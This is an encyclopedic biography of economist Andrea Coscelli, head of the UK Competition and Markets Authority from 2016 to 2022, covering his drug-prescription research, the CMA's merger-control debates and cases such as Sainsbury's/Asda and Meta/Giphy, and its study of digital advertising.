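# Andrea Coscelli, economist and head of the UK competition authority from 2016 to 2022

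## His career and the office of CMA chief executive

Andrea Coscelli (born 11 February 1969) is an Italian-British economist who ran the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) from July 2016 to July 2022. The CMA reviews mergers, investigates markets and enforces competition and consumer law in the UK. Coscelli is known mainly for advocating stricter merger control and special rules for the largest digital firms. Britain left the European Union during his tenure, and the CMA then began to review many of the large international deals it had previously left to the European Commission. He now heads the European practice of the consultancy Keystone.

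Competition authorities exist because firms with few rivals can raise prices, let quality slip or stop innovating. The usual measure of their work is consumer welfare, meaning what consumers gain or lose in price, quality, choice and innovation. An authority can err by blocking a harmless merger. It can also fail to stop harmful mergers or conduct, which economists call under-enforcement.

### Training and research

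Coscelli comes from Parma and took his first degree in economics at Bocconi University in Milan. He completed a doctorate at Stanford in 1997 under the economist Fiona Scott Morton, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Andrea Coscelli*. His subject was how new medicines come into use. The market for prescription drugs is hard for economists to analyse because the doctor picks the drug, the patient takes it, and in much of Europe a public health service pays for it at a price the state controls. A cheaper or slightly better product does not necessarily win customers, and it is not obvious what does.

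In *The Importance of Doctors' and Patients' Preferences in the Prescription Decision*, Coscelli (2000) asked how far habit explains why drug brands keep their market shares. He studied submarkets in which several brands contain the same molecule. Where those brands cannot compete on price, doctors have little medical or financial reason to favour one over another, yet market shares persist. Some doctors may have a fixed preference for a brand, or prescribing a brand once may make them more likely to prescribe it again. Total sales figures cannot separate these explanations, so Coscelli used panel data, which follow the same people over time, to estimate the probability of a switch between brands, given the characteristics of the doctor and the patient and, above all, the doctor's previous prescriptions.

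Past choices mattered significantly for both doctors and patients. Coscelli cautiously inferred that small individual habits can add up to "sticky and persistent market shares" across a whole market. A newcomer can therefore match an established product exactly and still sell little. The finding concerns brands that cannot undercut each other, so it does not readily extend to markets where an entrant can cut its price.

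The paper was part of a wider research programme. Coscelli's *TMR Research Proposal*, written for a European Union fellowship, set out a series of studies using prescription data from the Istituto Superiore di Sanità, Italy's national health institute. His earlier discussion paper, *Entry of New Drugs and doctors' Prescriptions* (1996), examined which doctors adopt new products. When a new drug was equivalent to an existing one, the best predictor of adoption was how widely a doctor already spread prescriptions across the drugs in that field. He also found that doctors were not loyal to the same manufacturer across fields of treatment.

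Both habit and lack of information can keep doctors from prescribing a new drug. In *An empirical model of learning and patient spillovers in new drug entry*, Coscelli and Shum (2004) modelled how doctors came to adopt omeprazole, then a new anti-ulcer drug. In the model, a doctor is initially uncertain how omeprazole compares with older drugs. Each patient who takes it provides a noisy signal of its quality, which the doctor uses to update their belief by Bayes' rule. How informative a patient is can depend on the diagnosis, and what the doctor learns from one kind of patient can carry over to another. They fitted the model to three years of doctors' complete prescription histories. In an earlier solo paper on omeprazole, *Characterizing Informational Barriers to Entry in the Anti-Ulcer Drug Market*, Shum (1998) found that first-hand experience explained almost all of the drug's spread,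 and marketing very little.

### Consulting, Ofcom and the OFT question

Coscelli then spent more than ten years in the private sector. The government's announcement of September 2013, *New competition authority completes leadership team*, confirms that he worked for two consultancies, NERA and Charles River Associates (CRA). He was also an associate director at a third, Lexecon, and reached the rank of vice-president, equivalent to partner, at CRA, as the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice letter* (2022) records. (The committee, known as ACOBA, advised on jobs that former ministers and senior officials wished to take.)

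Economists in these firms work for companies under investigation, or sometimes for their rivals. They analyse which products compete with each other, estimate whether a merger would raise prices, and present the results to the authority. Competition Policy International's *Andrea Coscelli* describes his work on EU and UK merger notifications and on cases under the EU bans on anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position, with a focus on broadcasting and pharmaceuticals. So Coscelli first learned about merger control by working for companies seeking approval.

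In 2003, while at Lexecon, Coscelli co-founded the Association of Competition Economics (ACE) with John Fingleton, who then chaired the Irish Competition Authority, and Patrick Rey of the Toulouse School of Economics. The association brings together economists from government, business and universities, and its steering committee reserves seats for each group. ACE's *Governance* page lists him among the agency members for 2014–16, when he was at the CMA, and among the consultants from 2023, when he was at Keystone.

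He moved into the public sector in 2008, when he joined Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, where he became a director of economic analysis. He worked on telecoms market reviews, competition cases and radio spectrum. One review dealt with mobile call termination, the charge one phone company pays another to connect calls to that company's customers. The caller's network can't get this connection from anyone else, so even a small mobile operator has a kind of monopoly over calls to its own subscribers.

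His official biographies list no post at the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA predecessor that carried out first-stage merger reviews until 2014. The September 2013 announcement lists OFT jobs for two of his new colleagues, Sonya Branch and Erik Wilson, while Coscelli's entry lists consultancy followed by Ofcom. He gave expert evidence to the OFT, according to Competition Policy International. Fingleton, his co-founder at ACE, later ran the OFT, starting in 2005.

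### Markets and mergers, from November 2013

Parliament created the CMA by combining the OFT's competition work, and some of its consumer work, with the Competition Commission, which had handled in-depth inquiries. The new body legally came into existence on 1 October 2013 and took up its full powers on 1 April 2014. Vince Cable, then Business Secretary, announced Coscelli's appointment as executive director for markets and mergers on 11 September 2013. Coscelli started that November, with a seat on the board.

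His directorate covered merger control, inquiries into whole markets, and the CMA's work in regulated sectors such as energy and telecoms. Five directors initially reported to him. Two came from the OFT, two from the Competition Commission and one from a law firm, according to the biographies in the CMA's *Competition and Markets Authority announces next wave of senior appointments* (2013). Coscelli had to combine staff from the OFT and the Competition Commission into one team, and he came from neither body.

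For example, that team handled the retail banking investigation, an in-depth inquiry into personal current accounts and small-business banking that the CMA opened in November 2014. Independent members led it, and CMA staff gathered and analysed much of the evidence. The members reported in August 2016 that the older, larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers, and that smaller and newer banks struggled to grow. Only about 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year, partly because accounts were hard to compare. The cost of an account depended on how the customer used it, and only the customer's existing bank had that information.

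The group chose behavioural remedies, which set rules for how a business acts. It did not break up the large banks, which would have been a structural remedy, one that changes who owns a business. The best-known behavioural remedy, Open Banking, required the nine largest current account providers to build common, secure interfaces through which customers could let another firm see their transactions or make payments for them. A comparison service could then use a customer's real spending to work out which account would cost least.

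It is hard to say how much of this was Coscelli's doing. He headed the directorate for most of the inquiry and had been acting chief executive for about five weeks when the final report came out, but the group decided the findings and the remedy.

### Chief executive, 2016 to 2022

Alex Chisholm, the CMA's first chief executive, left on 3 July 2016 to become the senior official at the Department of Energy and Climate Change. The UK had voted to leave the European Union ten days earlier. The CMA announced that Coscelli would immediately replace Chisholm as acting chief executive. Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, made the appointment permanent a year later, in July 2017, as reported in Credit Connect's *Competition and Markets Authority name new CEO* (2017). Rachel Merelie filled Coscelli's previous post on an acting basis until March 2018, when the CMA named Andrea Gomes da Silva to the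 role.

Coscelli received a CBE for services to competitive markets in the 2020 New Year Honours. That March, as the first Covid-19 lockdown was beginning, Business Secretary Alok Sharma reappointed him until July 2022. In a statement printed in WiredGov's *Andrea Coscelli CBE reappointed as CEO of Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), he called the pandemic the immediate priority and urged the CMA to "not be afraid to make tough decisions" after Brexit.

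In January 2022 Coscelli announced that he would not seek another term (Dunton, 2022, *CMA chief exec announces plan to step down*). Sarah Cardell, the general counsel, was due to take over as interim chief executive on 26 July. She had joined the leadership team in the same round of appointments as Coscelli in 2013. ACOBA gives his last day as 27 July 2022.

### What Brexit changed

While the UK belonged to the EU, the European Commission normally had sole charge of mergers above certain turnover thresholds and led many of the largest investigations of companies' conduct. This arrangement lasted until the transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Since then the CMA has been able to examine the same global deals and conduct in parallel with the Commission. In its summary of the year to March 2022, the CMA gave two examples of cases under its new powers: the chip company NVIDIA's attempt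 to buy the chip designer Arm, and Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers track people from site to site.

The CMA also took on new functions. Its Office for the Internal Market monitors trade between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and its Subsidy Advice Unit advises public bodies on large subsidies. Ministers had the CMA set up a Digital Markets Unit in 2021, though the unit had no statutory powers of its own while Coscelli was in office.

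The CMA had to recruit before anyone knew the terms of Brexit. In July 2018 the National Audit Office's *Exiting the EU* put the need at 240 extra staff for existing competition and consumer work, an increase of 39%, which implies a starting point of a little over 600 people. Another 46 would set up a new function policing state aid, the EU's legal term for government subsidies to business. Additional funding for 2018–19 came to £23.6 million. The government later chose a domestic subsidy regime instead, in which the CMA advises but does not police.

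In his farewell post, *Andrea Coscelli reflects on his time at the CMA*, Coscelli (2022) wrote that the organisation had grown by more than 50%. He gave no base year, but the figure fits the earlier forecast, in which the two groups of recruits add up to about 46% of the starting staff, before any allowance for digital work. Part of the growth went into the DaTA unit, a team of data scientists and engineers. However, the National Audit Office (2022) observed that UK regulators had lost access to a range of arrangements for sharing data and cooperating with their EU counterparts. More money and staff did not make up for this loss, which matters when several authorities examine one deal.

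The CMA estimated that it returned at least £22.50 for every £1 it spent, against a government target of £10, and that it saved consumers about £2 billion a year over the three years to March 2022. Together, these figures imply spending of somewhat under £90 million a year. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what prices would have been without the CMA's action. The total is also imprecise, since Coscelli's farewell post gives £7 billion over three years, while £2 billion a year would make £6 billion.

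### Who decides what

UK law does not oblige companies to notify a merger, so CMA staff watch for deals and can open an investigation themselves, even after a deal is complete. During Coscelli's term, they could investigate if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, or if the merged firm would supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased that share.

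Phase 1, the initial review, lasts up to 40 working days. A senior official decides whether there is a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, the legal test for a harmful merger. The bar is deliberately low because Phase 1 is meant to pick out deals that deserve a closer look. If the official finds such a prospect, the companies can offer a remedy, often the sale of the overlapping part of the business. If they offer none, or the offer falls short, the case goes to Phase 2.

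A separate panel of outsiders handles Phase 2. The Business Secretary appoints its members, who usually have backgrounds in law, economics, business or accountancy, for terms of up to eight years. *Government appoints new members to Competition and Markets Authority Panel* reports that Greg Clark named 16 of them in one round. At least three panel members form a group for each case. They have 24 weeks, with a possible eight-week extension, to decide whether a substantial lessening of competition is more likely than not. The group also chooses the remedy and can prohibit the deal.

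Few mergers reach a Phase 2 investigation. In 2021–22 CMA staff looked at a record 827 mergers, and the CMA conducted 60 Phase 1 and 10 Phase 2 investigations. It prohibited three of the deals.

Inquiries into whole markets are divided in a similar way. Staff carry out a market study, which may last up to a year and can end in recommendations. The two studies that the CMA finished in 2021–22, on electric vehicle charging and children's social care, both ended this way. If the problem looks serious enough for compulsory remedies, the CMA's board can refer the market for a full investigation. A group from the panel then has 18 months, or 24 at most, to decide whether some feature of the market harms competition. It can impose remedies even if no firm has broken the law, and the banks built Open Banking as a result of such a remedy.

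Enforcement cases concern firms that may have broken the law, for instance by fixing prices with a rival or abusing a dominant position. Staff investigate and, if the evidence supports it, set out formal objections, to which the firm replies. Two or three decision-makers, who are not panel members, then rule on the case. The CMA told ACOBA that this arrangement guards against pressure on any one person. Four rulings in enforcement cases in 2021–22 brought fines of £404.1 million, the highest total on record. In Coscelli's time, the CMA could not fine a firm under consumer law for misleading its customers. It had to negotiate commitments or go to court, as it did against Teletext Holidays over refunds.

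Companies can challenge most of these decisions before a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In merger and market investigation cases, the judges decide whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but do not substitute their own view of the evidence. If they find against the CMA, they usually send the matter back to it. A firm found to have broken competition law gets a fuller hearing, in which the tribunal can reconsider the facts and change the fine.

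### What a chief executive controls

The chief executive therefore does not make the decisions for which the CMA is best known. The CMA told ACOBA that Coscelli's formal duties were to answer for its spending as principal accounting officer, advise the board and oversee all the work of the executive staff. He also sat on the board and several internal committees. In practice, this gave him a large say over which problems the CMA pursued, how many people worked on them and what skills it hired. He did not have the final say even on these matters, because the board sets the overall strategy, and ministers choose the chair and chief executive and write the legislation.

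When the CMA supported Coscelli's application to join a consultancy, it told ACOBA that the law leaves "no influence from the Board and CEO" over panel decisions. It had reason to stress that separation. The board and chief executive do not vote on those decisions, but a chief executive can still influence which mergers reach a panel and the general approach to assessing them. A panel group sees only the mergers that officials send to it, and it relies on staff and budgets that the chief executive manages. The board on which Coscelli sat also approves the guidelines that explain how the CMA assesses mergers.

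Coscelli had a more direct say through policy advice, working with government officials on the reform of competition law, the planned rules for digital firms, and the new internal market and subsidy functions. In February 2020 Sajid Javid, the Chancellor, and Andrea Leadsom, the Business Secretary, wrote to him for advice on the state of competition in the UK, and the CMA published a report on the subject that November. He shared this advisory role with the chair. *The Competition and Markets Authority* (Tyrie, 2021) reprints the ministers' letter next to a much longer one that Andrew Tyrie, as CMA chairman, had sent to the Business Secretary a year earlier.

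Coscelli's public statements could blur the line between his decisions and those of the CMA's panel members. He listed the 2019 decision to block a merger between the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Asda among the highlights of his tenure, and explained that "we believed" the deal could make groceries more expensive. "We" here means the CMA, but an independent group of panel members made that decision, and Coscelli had no vote in it.

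## How he argued for stricter merger control

Coscelli thought that authorities had let too many mergers through, above all in digital markets. He could not vote on a merger at Phase 2, but he argued publicly about how the CMA should assess them. Assessing a merger means comparing what would happen if the deal went ahead with what would happen if it did not, and nobody can observe both. Much of the dispute over how strict to be is therefore about what an authority should do when it cannot forecast well.

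The early evidence for this was mixed. In 2019 he presented a review by Lear, an Italian consultancy, of how the CMA's predecessors had assessed digital mergers they cleared. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA invites views on digital mergers while French shelve plans*, Lear found possible gaps in the analysis but no clear harm to competition as a result, and pointed to some significant benefits.

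### The 2020 speech

Coscelli argued at greatest length for stricter merger control in *Speech at GCR Live* (Coscelli, 2020), which he gave at a conference on telecoms, media and technology. He asked whether the CMA was becoming more interventionist and gave four reasons why it might be, or might look that way. Two applied to all mergers and two to "dynamic" markets, where products and business models change quickly.

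Coscelli argued first that the number of mergers the CMA blocks in a year depends on which mergers companies propose, and that companies had lately been proposing to combine direct rivals in markets that already had few competitors. In such a market, even a small firm may be keeping prices down. His examples included Sainsbury's and Asda, the assistive-technology makers Tobii and Smartbox, and the cleaning-chemical suppliers Ecolab and Holchem.

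The CMA was also using more kinds of evidence. Its staff read the companies' internal documents, asking who wrote each one, for whom and why, because what a company tells its board can differ from what it tells the regulator. They also studied how the buyer had valued its target, since an unusually high price can mean that the buyer is paying to get rid of a future competitor. PayPal, for example, valued the payments firm iZettle far above the figure proposed for iZettle's stock market flotation. The CMA examined the valuation and the expected savings, and concluded that they justified the price. The new evidence could therefore also help merging companies, but Coscelli expected these first two factors to produce more interventions overall.

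Market shares and records of customers switching are less useful in a dynamic market, because they describe the past. A firm that has just launched a disruptive product may have a tiny share but strong prospects. The CMA therefore has to decide with less certainty than it would like. Coscelli rejected the conclusion of some lawyers and economists that it should then leave the merger alone, calling this wrong as a matter of standard economics. The legal question at Phase 2 is whether a substantial lessening of competition is more likely than not, which the CMA can answer however uncertain the future is. If the evidence points to a 55% probability, it should act.

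His last argument was that a behavioural remedy written today may not suit the market in three years, and that someone has to monitor it for as long as it lasts. The CMA's reviews of its past remedies had consistently found structural ones more effective and durable. He said prohibition was often the only remedy that would work in dynamic markets. He praised the results of the CMA's banking inquiry, which relied on behavioural remedies, but that inquiry dealt with a market that already worked badly. With a proposed merger, the authority can keep the competition that exists by stopping the deal.

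### Why tipping raised the stakes

Coscelli did not treat wrongly clearing a merger and wrongly blocking one as equal errors. He thought that wrongly clearing a merger was especially harmful in markets prone to tipping, where a service gains value as more people use it and one firm tends to end up with most of the customers. Firms in these markets compete mainly to become the dominant supplier, because little competition remains once one of them has won.

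If the dominant firm buys its most promising challenger, that contest never takes place. Consumers lose the price cuts or product improvements both firms would have made to win them over, and they may be left with the worse firm. High prices after a bad merger would attract entrants in an ordinary market, but in a market that has tipped, an entrant has to persuade users to leave the service everyone else is on.

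Coscelli listed past mergers that some people regard as mistakes, and his examples vary in strength. Google's purchase of DoubleClick is among the stronger ones, because the CMA later estimated that Google had over 90% of one part of the UK advertising technology market. Instagram is harder to judge, because its success under Facebook may mean either that Facebook bought a future rival or that Facebook was good at developing it. He also cited Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, pointing to internal messages in which employees discussed manipulating safety regulators, but the messages do not show that the merger caused this behaviour.

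Several of the academic works he relied on were about the United States. One contributor to Financier Worldwide's *Evolving antitrust* accepted that important studies had found rising concentration there, but said the finding was not universal and that changes in Europe seemed less dramatic.

### Consumer welfare and the call for caution

In February 2021, Coscelli gave the Bannerman lecture, *Ahead of the curve*, organised with Australia's competition authority. He discussed three principles that had guided competition authorities for decades: judge cases by their effect on consumers, be cautious when uncertain, and prefer competition to regulation. He thought none of them was necessarily wrong, but said that together they had caused authorities to fall behind as digital platforms grew.

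He defended the first principle against people who wanted authorities to protect workers, small businesses or national industries as well. If a merger would raise prices but save jobs, somebody has to decide how large a price rise those jobs are worth, and he doubted that unelected officials should. He quoted Bill Kovacic, a non-executive director of the CMA, who said that an authority with several goals would have to explain the "exchange rate" between them.

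Coscelli wanted consumer welfare interpreted broadly. He thought privacy, quality or innovation could be the main issue in a case, particularly where the service is free. Even the resilience of supply chains could count, to the extent that it affected consumers over time. He also saw a bias in the evidence authorities receive, because nearly all of it comes from the companies and their advisers, while consumers say little, and even less once a case reaches court.

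In July 2022, the month he left office, he sounded less satisfied with this framework. He told the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, that the way economists usually look at competition was somewhat narrow. The remark is compatible with the lecture, since an authority can keep consumer welfare as its aim and still measure it too narrowly. But his emphasis had changed since 2021, when he was mostly warning against adding other aims.

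Coscelli traced the case for caution to the American judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook. It holds that market forces will eventually correct a wrongly permitted merger, but that nothing corrects a wrong prohibition, which deters investment. Coscelli accepted that over-enforcement could chill investment. However, he denied that markets would correct themselves once they had tipped towards one firm, and said that later action against a dominant firm was often too slow to prevent irreversible harm. He also argued that authorities faced less uncertainty because they knew more about digital markets than they had five years earlier, and that where uncertainty remained, doing nothing was also risky.

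He pointed out that the five largest digital firms had made 400 acquisitions worldwide between 2008 and 2018, and that competition authorities had blocked none of them. Looking at that figure and the markets concerned, he found it very hard to conclude that authorities had struck the right balance.

Authorities reviewed only a handful of the 400 deals, as the CMA acknowledged in *The SMS regime* (December 2020). It also accepted that most acquisitions by the most powerful digital firms were likely to be harmless and often beneficial. The figure of zero partly reflects rules that let most deals pass without review, and it does not show how many of those deals were harmful. Digital Merger Watch's *DMWs Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation* (2025) counted at least 191 acquisitions by the same five firms between 2019 and 2025, of which the European Commission investigated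 eight.

### A lower standard of proof

In the 2020 speech, Coscelli said only that the CMA was considering separate merger rules for firms with strategic market status (SMS), a designation then under discussion for the most powerful digital companies. By the time of the Bannerman lecture, the CMA had recommended these rules to the government, and he argued for their most contentious part, a lower standard of proof.

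The CMA gave several reasons why the ordinary rules might miss harmful deals. Start-ups often have little or no UK revenue, so they fall below the turnover threshold. The alternative threshold, based on share of supply, requires the two companies to overlap, but large digital companies often buy into neighbouring markets where they have no presence. Lear had found that the median company bought by Facebook was two and a half years old, and it is hard to tell whether a company that young would have become a rival. Undoing a deal may not help, because the buyer keeps what it has learned from the rival's data and algorithms.

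Under the proposal, SMS firms would tell the CMA about every acquisition on a form of about one page. They would need clearance before completing larger deals with a UK link. The legal test would still be a substantial lessening of competition. At Phase 2, however, the panel group could block a deal if it found a "realistic prospect" of that outcome, the standard officials already use at Phase 1. CMA guidance describes this as a likelihood that is more than fanciful but can be below 50%.

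An invented example shows the reason for the change. Suppose a dominant platform wants to buy a start-up. There is a 40% chance that the start-up would have become a serious rival, in which case the deal costs consumers £500 million. There is a 60% chance that it would not have, in which case the platform improves the product and consumers gain £50 million. The expected effect on consumers is:

(0.6 × £50m) − (0.4 × £500m) = £30m − £200m = −£170m

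On average the deal costs consumers £170 million. But the chance of harm is not above 50%, so a group applying the balance of probabilities has to clear it. That threshold makes sense if the possible harm and benefit are about the same size. Here the harm is ten times the benefit, so the expected loss exceeds the expected gain once the chance of harm passes about 9% (50 ÷ 550).

A lower standard would let the group block this deal, but it would not require anyone to do the calculation above. If the possible harm were £20 million instead of £500 million, the deal would have an expected benefit of £22 million, but the chance of harm would still be 40%. The group could block that deal too if £20 million counted as "substantial". That word sets a low bar, because the Competition Appeal Tribunal has held that a lessening of competition can be substantial without being large.

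In a 2019 report to the government, a panel led by the economist Jason Furman had proposed a test that deals with this problem, a "balance of harms" that would weigh the size of each possible effect as well as its likelihood. The CMA found the idea attractive in theory but unworkable. Nobody could put credible figures on all the possible harms and benefits of buying a young company, and the CMA feared that only mergers with provable benefits would be allowed. For much the same reason, it rejected reversing the burden of proof, which would have required companies to show that a deal was harmless.

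The main objection to the CMA's proposal was that founders and investors, many of whom hope to sell to a large technology company, may put less money into start-ups if such sales become harder. The CMA judged this risk limited, because firms would need clearance only for deals above a clear threshold, and deals that plainly raised no concerns would get a simplified review. The economics consultancy Oxera disagreed in its *Assessment of proposals for an SMS merger regime*, arguing that the CMA-led taskforce's evidence did not support a lower standard at Phase 2 and that the taskforce had underestimated the harm its proposal could do.

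The government, which had consulted on the change in July 2021, sided with the critics on this point. In its May 2022 response, *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets*, it dropped the lower standard, citing concerns about the unintended effect on investment in the UK, but kept the duty to report deals in advance. Coscelli had less than three months left in office.

Parliament put the reporting duty into Part 1 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. A designated firm must report a deal if it pays at least £25 million and its stake in a company with UK activities or customers reaches 15%, or rises above 25% or 50%. The CMA has five working days to confirm that the report is complete, and the firm must then wait five more before going ahead. In that time the CMA can open an investigation or order the companies to keep their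 businesses separate. The Act's merger chapter does not lower the standard of proof.

The Act did close one of the gaps the CMA had identified. Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* describes a new threshold that applies even if the deal adds nothing to the buyer's share of supply. The threshold targets "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a small one to stop it becoming a rival, and mergers between companies that do not compete directly.

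### Three mergers

Three of the best-known cases from Coscelli's term show how panel groups applied the existing standard. They reached different results.

Sainsbury's and Asda, the second- and third-largest British supermarket chains, announced their merger on 30 April 2018. That day a live microphone caught the Sainsbury's chief executive singing "We're in the Money", Geoffrey Lyons recalled in his interview with Coscelli for *Civil Service World*. The inquiry group assessed competition nationally and around individual stores. If Sainsbury's raises its prices, it loses some shoppers to Asda. After a merger, the combined company would keep the money those shoppers spend, so it would have more reason to raise prices. That incentive grows with the number of shoppers who see the other chain as their next choice and with the profit each brings.

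The companies went to the tribunal during the inquiry and won more time to respond to the evidence. They also offered to sell between 125 and 150 supermarkets and promised £1 billion a year in price cuts. The group prohibited the merger on 25 April 2019. It expected higher prices or worse service in stores, online and at many petrol stations, and found that only blocking the merger completely would prevent this.

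**Amazon and Deliveroo.** In May 2019 Amazon led a funding round that would give it a 16% stake in the food delivery company Deliveroo. CMA staff interviewed Amazon's senior managers at Phase 1. Coscelli said in his 2020 speech that US authorities regularly use such interviews. Amazon had closed its own UK restaurant delivery service in 2018, and officials feared that the investment would discourage it from returning. They also saw the two companies as potential rivals in fast grocery delivery. The case went to Phase 2 in December 2019.

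In April 2020 the group provisionally cleared the deal because the pandemic had pushed Deliveroo close to collapse. Deliveroo's finances then improved and the group dropped that reasoning, but it still cleared the investment on 4 August 2020 because it did not expect a stake of only 16% to reduce competition substantially. Oxera made the deal its main case study of the proposed SMS rules. It was a natural choice, since officials had found a realistic prospect of harm but the group cleared the deal because harm was not more likely than not. With the lower standard and Amazon designated, the group might have blocked it, although the evidence gathered at Phase 2 could also have removed the concern altogether.

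Facebook bought Giphy, a library of GIFs (short looping images), in May 2020. Giphy had no revenue in the UK. On 30 November 2021 the group ordered Facebook, by then renamed Meta, to sell it. Meta could have cut off rival social networks from Giphy's images or demanded more user data in return for them. Giphy had also begun selling advertising in the United States, and the group thought Giphy might have brought this business to Britain and competed with Facebook there.

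Meta appealed. In June 2022 the tribunal upheld the CMA's reasoning on competition but found that the CMA had wrongly withheld relevant information from Meta during the inquiry. The CMA reconsidered the case and again ordered a sale in October 2022, after Coscelli had left. Meta accepted the decision and sold Giphy to Shutterstock in 2023 for $53 million.

The Giphy case complicates the argument for a lower standard of proof. Giphy was a young company with no UK revenue that might have become a rival, the kind of target that the CMA had said would be hard to protect under the balance of probabilities. Yet the CMA's inquiry group met that standard, and the tribunal accepted its findings on competition. The existing law therefore did not always prevent the CMA from acting against such mergers, though one successful case does not show how many others would have failed.

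### Did the CMA intervene too much?

The economist Ben Dubowitz and the competition lawyer Simon Pritchard have presented the most data for the charge that the CMA intervened too much. In *Merger outcomes before and after the ‘CMA reset’* (2026), they examined 344 significant outcomes between 2003 and 2025, counting deals that went to Phase 2, needed remedies at Phase 1, were referred to the European Commission, or collapsed during review. They found that outcomes were broadly stable until 2017, followed by a "sharp and persistent spike" in failed deals and in action against foreign mergers from 2018 to 2023.

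Most of the increase came before Brexit gave the CMA new powers in 2021. Dubowitz and Pritchard attribute it mainly to a change of policy in 2018, when the CMA became more concerned about under-enforcement. BIICL's *Competition Law Forum discussion* also notes that some of the most controversial interventions came before Brexit and involved targets with no UK revenue or assets. Dubowitz and Pritchard both work for firms that advise merging companies, as Coscelli once did.

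Coscelli replied in the 2020 speech that companies had proposed more harmful mergers, that the CMA had better evidence, and that it had learned from past mistakes. The first point can explain a bad year or two but is less convincing for a spike that lasted six years. With the other two, he largely conceded that the CMA had changed its approach, and the main disagreement is whether it should have. Nicole Kar of Linklaters, who worked on the Sainsbury's and Asda deal, left that question open when she told Bloomberg, in *Big Tech’s UK Antitrust Cop Steps Down With Job Not Quite Done*, that he had made the CMA a global watchdog "for good or for bad".

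A rise in the number of blocked mergers is equally consistent with an authority that has become too strict and one that used to be too lenient. To tell which, someone would have to work out what would have happened if the blocked deals had gone ahead, and Chambers' *Why is the CMA becoming more interventionist* points out that nobody has systematically reviewed this. Researchers have instead studied mergers that authorities cleared, and have generally found the clearances justified. These findings count against Coscelli's claim of past under-enforcement, though an average over many clearances could hide a few very harmful errors, the kind that worried him.

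The counts also leave out deals that companies never propose because they expect a prohibition. They don't measure the time a review takes or the uncertainty it creates for the companies either. Frontier Economics' *Tough on mergers, or just misunderstood?* stresses this second omission, with an example from after Coscelli's tenure. The CMA took more than a year to decide that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a formal review.

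The CMA's merger interventions have since fallen sharply. The government removed the authority's chair in January 2025 and pressed it to do more for economic growth. At a later House of Commons committee hearing, a member observed that the CMA had blocked no mergers in the previous year, for the first time since 2017. Compass Lexecon (2026) found that a lack of deals did not explain the fall. The CMA appeared to have stopped calling in some mergers that it would probably have investigated before.

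## The case for regulating large digital firms and checking algorithms

Merger control can stop a dominant firm from buying its rivals, but it doesn't address the power the firm already has. Coscelli wanted standing rules for the largest digital firms to deal with that power, and a specialist unit to enforce them. Much of his evidence came from the CMA's study of online platforms and digital advertising, which ran from July 2019 to July 2020.

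### The advertising study

Google and Facebook charge most users nothing and earn their money from advertisers. They took around 80% of the about £14 billion spent on digital advertising in the UK in 2019, according to SCL's *CMA publishes final report on online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020). A large share does not prove that a firm can overcharge, so CMA staff looked for a price they could compare and found one in search advertising, where Google's main competitor was Microsoft's Bing.

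Four of the officials involved, including Thornton and Jenkins, later described how the CMA compared advertising prices on Google and Bing. When someone searches, the search engine runs an instant auction among advertisers, taking account of their bids and the relevance of their adverts. The winner usually pays only if the user clicks. A click from someone looking for a mortgage is worth far more than one from someone looking for song lyrics, so a comparison of average prices would partly reflect what people search for on each site. The CMA used its legal powers to obtain records of every UK search on Google and Bing in one week of 2020, 3 to 4 billion in all, and compared the price of the top text advert for the same query on the same type of device. A click on Google cost 30% to 40% more on average than one on Bing.

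Google's clicks might be worth more, for instance if its users are more likely to buy. To check this, the staff looked at the ratio of the price the advertiser paid to its winning bid. If the bid reflects what a click is worth to the advertiser, a higher ratio means that the search engine captures more of that value. The ratio was 20% to 30% higher on Google than on Bing for mobile searches, and 10% to 20% higher for desktop searches. More valuable clicks therefore did not seem to explain the whole gap, though they may explain a good part of it on desktop.

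One weakness of the check is that between 40% and 50% of Google's UK search advertising revenue came from advertisers who let a Google algorithm set their bids, and those bids are a less reliable guide to what a click is worth. Bing is also an imperfect benchmark because it had less than 10% of UK searches, and nobody knows what either company would charge in a fully competitive market. The 30% to 40% price gap is good evidence that Google had some power over prices, but it does not measure how much Google overcharged.

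The same team found no such gap in Google's systems for placing adverts on other companies' websites. When Google handled both the buying and selling sides, it kept about 30% of what advertisers spent, similar to or slightly below other estimates for the market.

The CMA returned to search prices when it investigated Google again in 2025. Its *Appendix B* shows that the average click cost more on Bing because 80% to 90% of Bing's clicks came from desktop computers, where adverts are more expensive. On the same type of device, Google's clicks had cost more than Bing's since 2017 on desktop and since 2021 on mobile. These figures are a weaker test than the 2020 comparison because they do not match individual queries, but they cover a much longer period.

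### From market power to regulation

Coscelli set out the case for regulation in *Digital Markets*, a speech he gave by video to the Fordham Competition Law Institute's conference in October 2020. He argued that firms such as Google and Facebook had held substantial market power for years because their services became more useful as more people used them. They could use that power to move into neighbouring markets, and their position there then helped to protect the original business. Many companies could reach customers only through these platforms, which could impose poor terms on them or shut out those that threatened to become rivals. Consumers ended up with less choice and innovation, and paid more for ordinary goods when sellers passed on the cost of advertising.

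He then said that existing tools were "clearly not sufficient". The speech offered little support for this claim, even though the CMA could already open market investigations, an unusually strong tool that does not require a breach of the law. As Hausfeld's *Festina lente (make haste, slowly)* points out, the CMA had concluded that the legal test for such an investigation was met but declined to open one.

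After the speech, Antonio Bavasso, a competition lawyer at Allen & Overy, asked Coscelli about this. Coscelli replied that a market investigation lets a competition authority act as a "one-off regulator", according to the transcript, Fordham Competition Law Institute's *47th Annual Conference on International Antitrust Law and Policy* (2020). He said this had worked well for airports, where the CMA's predecessor broke up a company that owned several of them and left the new owners to compete. Digital advertising was more complicated. Someone would have to design narrow rules, watch what happened and adjust them, as regulators do in energy and telecoms. He added that if the government did not legislate, the CMA would return to the issue and use its existing powers.

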